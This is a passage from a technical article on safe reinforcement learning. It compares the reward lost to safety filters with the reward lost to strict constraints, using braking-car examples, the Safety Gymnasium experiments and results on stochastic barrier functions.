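Under these premises, the agent stays in the feasible set throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges when the filter is part of the environment. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, the same policy run through the same filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of $J_{\text{safe}}$.

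The proof of the last claim compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered environment, the agent may propose anything, and the filter decides what happens:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Bigl[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Bigr], \qquad s' \text{ follows from } \phi(s,a).$$

The best safe policy instead satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Bigr], \qquad s' \text{ follows from } a.$$

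The first condition makes every corrected action safe, so the filtered maximum cannot exceed the safe one. The second lets the agent carry out any safe action by proposing it, so the filtered maximum cannot be smaller. The two equations are therefore the same, and they have only one solution because of the discount factor, so the optimal values are equal. A policy whose actions pass through the filter also earns the same reward in both settings, because the executed actions are the same.

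Suppose in some state coasting is worth 8 but could lead to a crash, braking gently is worth 5, and braking fully is worth 3. A perfect filter replaces coasting with full braking, so the three proposals are worth 3, 5 and 3, and the best is still worth 5, the same as under the best safe policy. A filter that also replaces gentle braking makes all three worth 3, so the filter loss is 2. Under a perfect filter, the choice of replacement does not affect the optimum, because an optimal policy can propose safe actions and never trigger the correction.

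### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated wheeled robot. In one task it drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it drove along a circle as fast as possible. A wall surrounded the robot in both tasks. They trained a fallback policy and a safety value, then built two filters from them. The value filter relies on the learned safety value. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated robot comes to a safe stop.

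The experiments compared SAC with each filter, SAC without a filter, and CPO, with five training runs each. The rollout filter had no violations in 100,000 training steps on the goal task or 150,000 on the circle task. The value filter had some violations because its network makes errors, but fewer than SAC alone or CPO.

On the goal task, SAC reached about the same return with either filter as without one. CPO was far behind at that point and needed much longer training to catch up. On the circle task, SAC earned a clearly higher return with the rollout filter than with the value filter or no filter, and CPO stayed below that return even after converging. The rollout filter also sped up learning there, probably because an unfiltered agent often hits the wall when it drives fast along the circle.

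These results fit the theorem, but the filter loss cannot be computed from them because $J_{\text{safe}}$ is unknown for these tasks. Unfiltered SAC does not provide an upper bound either, because ending its episodes at the first violation also gave it an incentive to avoid violations. On the circle task, the two filters used the same fallback policy but earned different rewards, which suggests that the choice of filter still affects reward in practice.

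The violation counts also leave out any violations during the filter's training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy had on the goal task. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve many tasks, as long as the robot and the hazards stay the same.

### How realistic are the premises?

**The filter is perfect.** This is the hardest premise to meet. Oh and colleagues report that exact computation of the safety value does not scale beyond six state variables, and their tasks had 40 and 72 sensor readings. The rollout filter guarantees safety in the simulator, but it is not perfect, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments. The filter rejects an action if its own fallback policy cannot stop the robot in time, even if a better fallback could.

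A simulator can start every episode in the feasible set by placing the robot well away from every hazard, but a car on a real road may switch on its safety filter 10 metres from a wall at 12 m/s, when no safe action is left.

The assumption that nothing changes over time can fail. Rain, for example, leaves fewer safe actions at a given speed. A shield that learns its own model, such as Goodall and Belardinelli's, also changes during training, so the agent's filtered environment is not fixed.

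The theorem guarantees convergence with the filter only if the algorithm already has a convergence guarantee without it, as Q-learning with a finite table does, and still explores enough with the filter in place. Neural network policies usually have no such guarantee, so the loss from learning remains. Markgraf and colleagues likewise found that their two setups had equal optimal values but different training results.

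The theorem therefore rules out the filter loss only for the filter that is hardest to build. It does not rule out the strictness loss, because it compares the agent with the best policy that never fails rather than the best policy under an average limit.

### What an over-cautious filter costs

The braking car shows how large the filter loss can be. The car can brake at 5 m/s², but the filter may be based on a lower value. The last column gives the shortest time in which the car can reach the wall and stop there, starting 30 metres away at 10 m/s and never exceeding that speed.

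| Braking the filter assumes (m/s²) | Top speed 10 m from the wall (m/s) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s (m) | Time to reach the wall (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 4.25 |
| 2.5 | 7.1 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 33.3 | No allowed plan |

Assuming half the real braking strength cuts the top speed by 29% at every distance and makes this trip 25% longer. If the assumed braking strength is 1.5 m/s², the filter classifies even the starting state as one where a violation is unavoidable. A car that only needs to drive at 5 m/s at this distance loses no reward in any of these cases, because its best behaviour lies inside even the smallest safe set.

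A filter can also forbid too much even when it uses the full feasible set. For example, the barrier filter with $\alpha = 0.5$ makes the car brake early. The discrete barrier condition with $\eta = 1$ avoids this. With the car's exact safety value as the barrier, it gives a perfect filter.

Whether the cautious assumption is a mistake depends on which road conditions can occur. If the road may be icy, so that the brakes sometimes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², then 7.1 m/s is the true limit. The slower car then has no filter loss, and the reward it loses by driving slower is part of the strictness loss.

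### Which loss did earlier papers measure?

Several papers report that safety reduces performance, and their results do not contradict the theorem.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a task in which an agent must reach a goal without running out of fuel, though its moves have uncertain results. The shield, a kind of safety filter, makes the agent turn back to refuel before it could stray too far from a station. In episodes of about 13 steps, an unshielded agent often reaches the goal by risking an empty tank, while the shielded agent never reaches it. Because the risk is real, the lost reward is a strictness loss. The loss shrinks in longer episodes, where the shielded agent can keep trying until its moves turn out well.

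The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns which behaviour to block by generalising from bad outcomes. It gave the highest reward on most benchmarks but the lowest on two. According to the paper, the shield probably also blocked some useful exploration on those two, which would be a filter loss.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents playing a snake game did slightly worse with a risk threshold of 0.01 than with 0.5. The looser threshold lets the agent take more real risks, so the difference is probably mostly reward lost to the stricter limit. All the shielded agents still did better than the unshielded one during training.

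Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study filters that hand control to a backup policy. A typical backup brakes to a halt in front of an obstacle when it could steer around it. They define the recovery regret as the average of

$$V^*(s) - Q^*\bigl(s, \pi_{\text{backup}}(s)\bigr)$$

over the states the agent visits, counting zero wherever the backup does not act. Here $V^*$ is the best possible value and $Q^*$ is the value of taking the backup's action once and acting optimally afterwards. Their method, DMPS, replaces the backup's action by a short plan that also aims for reward. On 13 benchmarks it triggered the shield 76% less often than the plain version and earned 29% more.

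This loss comes mostly from learning rather than from the filter. The plain shield and the version with a planner both accept an action only if the same backup policy could recover from the resulting state. In a deterministic environment, the best policy under either version proposes only acceptable actions and never needs the backup, so the two optima should be equal. The planner helps because it gives the agent examples of good actions near obstacles, which the plain shield never provides.

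### When no policy can comply

The theorem is no use if the feasible set is empty, and random noise can easily make it empty. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a small example in which the state is a number that must stay between −1 and 1, and each new state is the controller's choice plus standard normal noise. Even with the best choice, which is always 0, the state falls outside this range with probability about 32% at each step.

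Widening the range to between −4 and 4 reduces the failure chance to about 6 in 100,000 per step, but because this is not zero, no policy complies with probability one from any state. A failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to about 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. According to *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a system with unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set with probability one.

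This applies only if the noise acts in every state. Suppose a car's braking force varies randomly with no lower limit, but nothing else disturbs the car. A moving car can then always crash, while a parked car stays parked, so the feasible set contains exactly the states in which the car is stationary.

Safety with probability one can still be possible in continuous time, because noise arrives in tiny amounts and a strong enough controller can counteract it. A 2021 paper stated that a common type of stochastic barrier function makes a system safe with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with a counterexample, and proves that another type, which grows without limit at the boundary, does give this guarantee. The control action then has to grow fast enough, relative to the noise, as the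 state approaches the boundary. Real motors have limits and act at intervals, so the guarantee does not carry over to them.

If a task never ends, accepting some risk does not remove the need for a region where safety is certain. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that, with bounded noise and a closed, bounded safe set, some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Intuitively, without such a region, every state has at least some minimum chance $p > 0$ of failing within some fixed number of steps $N$. The chance of surviving $k$ such periods is then at most $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) uses a related fact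 for systems with a controller.

### Assuming a bound on the noise

The simplest way out is to assume that the noise never exceeds some bound. Suppose the car's braking strength varies from step to step, with a normal distribution around 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.25. A cautious designer chooses how many standard deviations to allow for:

| Allowance | Assumed worst braking (m/s²) | Top speed 10 m from the wall (m/s) | Chance of weaker braking at least once in 1,000 steps |
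|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.5 | 9.5 | Almost 100% |
| 4 standard deviations | 4.0 | 8.9 | 3% |
| 6 standard deviations | 3.5 | 8.4 | About one in a million |

A single weak step rarely causes a crash, because the car can make up for it later, so the last column overstates the real danger. The constraint now holds with probability one in the model, and it holds in reality as long as the bound is correct. Cosner and colleagues object that planning for the worst case often makes the controller too conservative, since the worst disturbance is rare.

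Wu and colleagues offer a compromise for systems whose noise has a known bound. They use the bound alone to compute a region where safety is certain, then use samples of the noise to find more states from which the system will probably reach that region without failing on the way. If the car's braking varies between 4 and 6 m/s², it is certain to stop within 10 metres from 8.9 m/s. From 9.5 m/s it needs to average only about 4.5 m/s², so it will almost always stop within that distance, and it stays safe once it has stopped.

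### Limiting the probability of failure

If no bound is credible, a designer can limit the chance of failure over a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires the discrete barrier condition to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step, so the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. To guarantee a total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, $\delta$ must be about 1 in 100,000.

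Checking a probability as small as $\delta = 10^{-5}$ is hard when the designer does not know the noise distribution. One test needs only the mean and variance of the barrier's next value. It requires the mean to exceed the permitted minimum by $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations, which is 316 for this $\delta$. If the next value were normally distributed, 4.3 standard deviations would be enough. The extra margin is a filter loss caused by not knowing the noise distribution.

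Better inequalities can make these guarantees less conservative. Cosner and colleagues compare two bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set. Suppose a barrier starts at its maximum of 10, keeps at least 99% of its value on average at each step, and has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 per step. Over 100 steps, the older bound, which uses only averages, gives a failure probability of at most about 63%. Their bound also uses the variance and assumes that the barrier never falls more than 1 below its expected value in one step, which lowers the figure to about 3%.

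The method in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) checks how each action changes the long-term probability of safety, not just whether the next state is safe. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield with a recovery policy that handles endless tasks by giving each step its own risk budget. If these budgets add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and the recovery policy alone is safe enough from the start, the agent stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The budgets must shrink towards zero, so the agent must eventually be almost certain of safety at each step, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem. For example, if the budgets halve at every step and total 1%, the thirtieth is about 1 in 100 billion.

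A policy can also learn under such a limit without a filter. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability that an episode contains a constraint violation. Each update takes the step closest to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to a condition that keeps the estimated probability within the limit. With high probability, violations of the limit during training stay below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes.

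By their formula, the guarantee requires about 120,000 episodes for a single update to estimate the violation probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The number of episodes needed to estimate the gradient also grows with the number of weights in the policy. They ran the trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, but acknowledge that this implementation does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

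### Minimising the violation

The remaining option is to accept that some states are doomed and change the goal there. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) argues that pursuing reward makes no sense where a violation is certain. In such states its agent only minimises future violations, as do the agents in the method of Yu and colleagues and in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). Full braking slows the doomed car from 12 m/s to 6.6 m/s at impact, which removes about 70% of the crash energy.

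The designer has to decide how to compare violations. Suppose one action leads to a single violation of size 3 and another to ten violations of size 1. An agent that minimises the largest violation picks the second action, and one that minimises the total picks the first. The methods in both papers learn from recorded data, so the agent must also learn which states are feasible. If it labels a feasible state as infeasible, it gives up reward unnecessarily. If it labels an infeasible state as feasible, it keeps pursuing reward when it should be limiting violations.

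This approach works when few states are doomed. If unbounded noise acts in every state, every state is doomed, and an agent that followed the rule literally would ignore reward. The designer must therefore first choose a noise bound or an acceptable failure probability, and use least-violation recovery only in states that still have no safe action.
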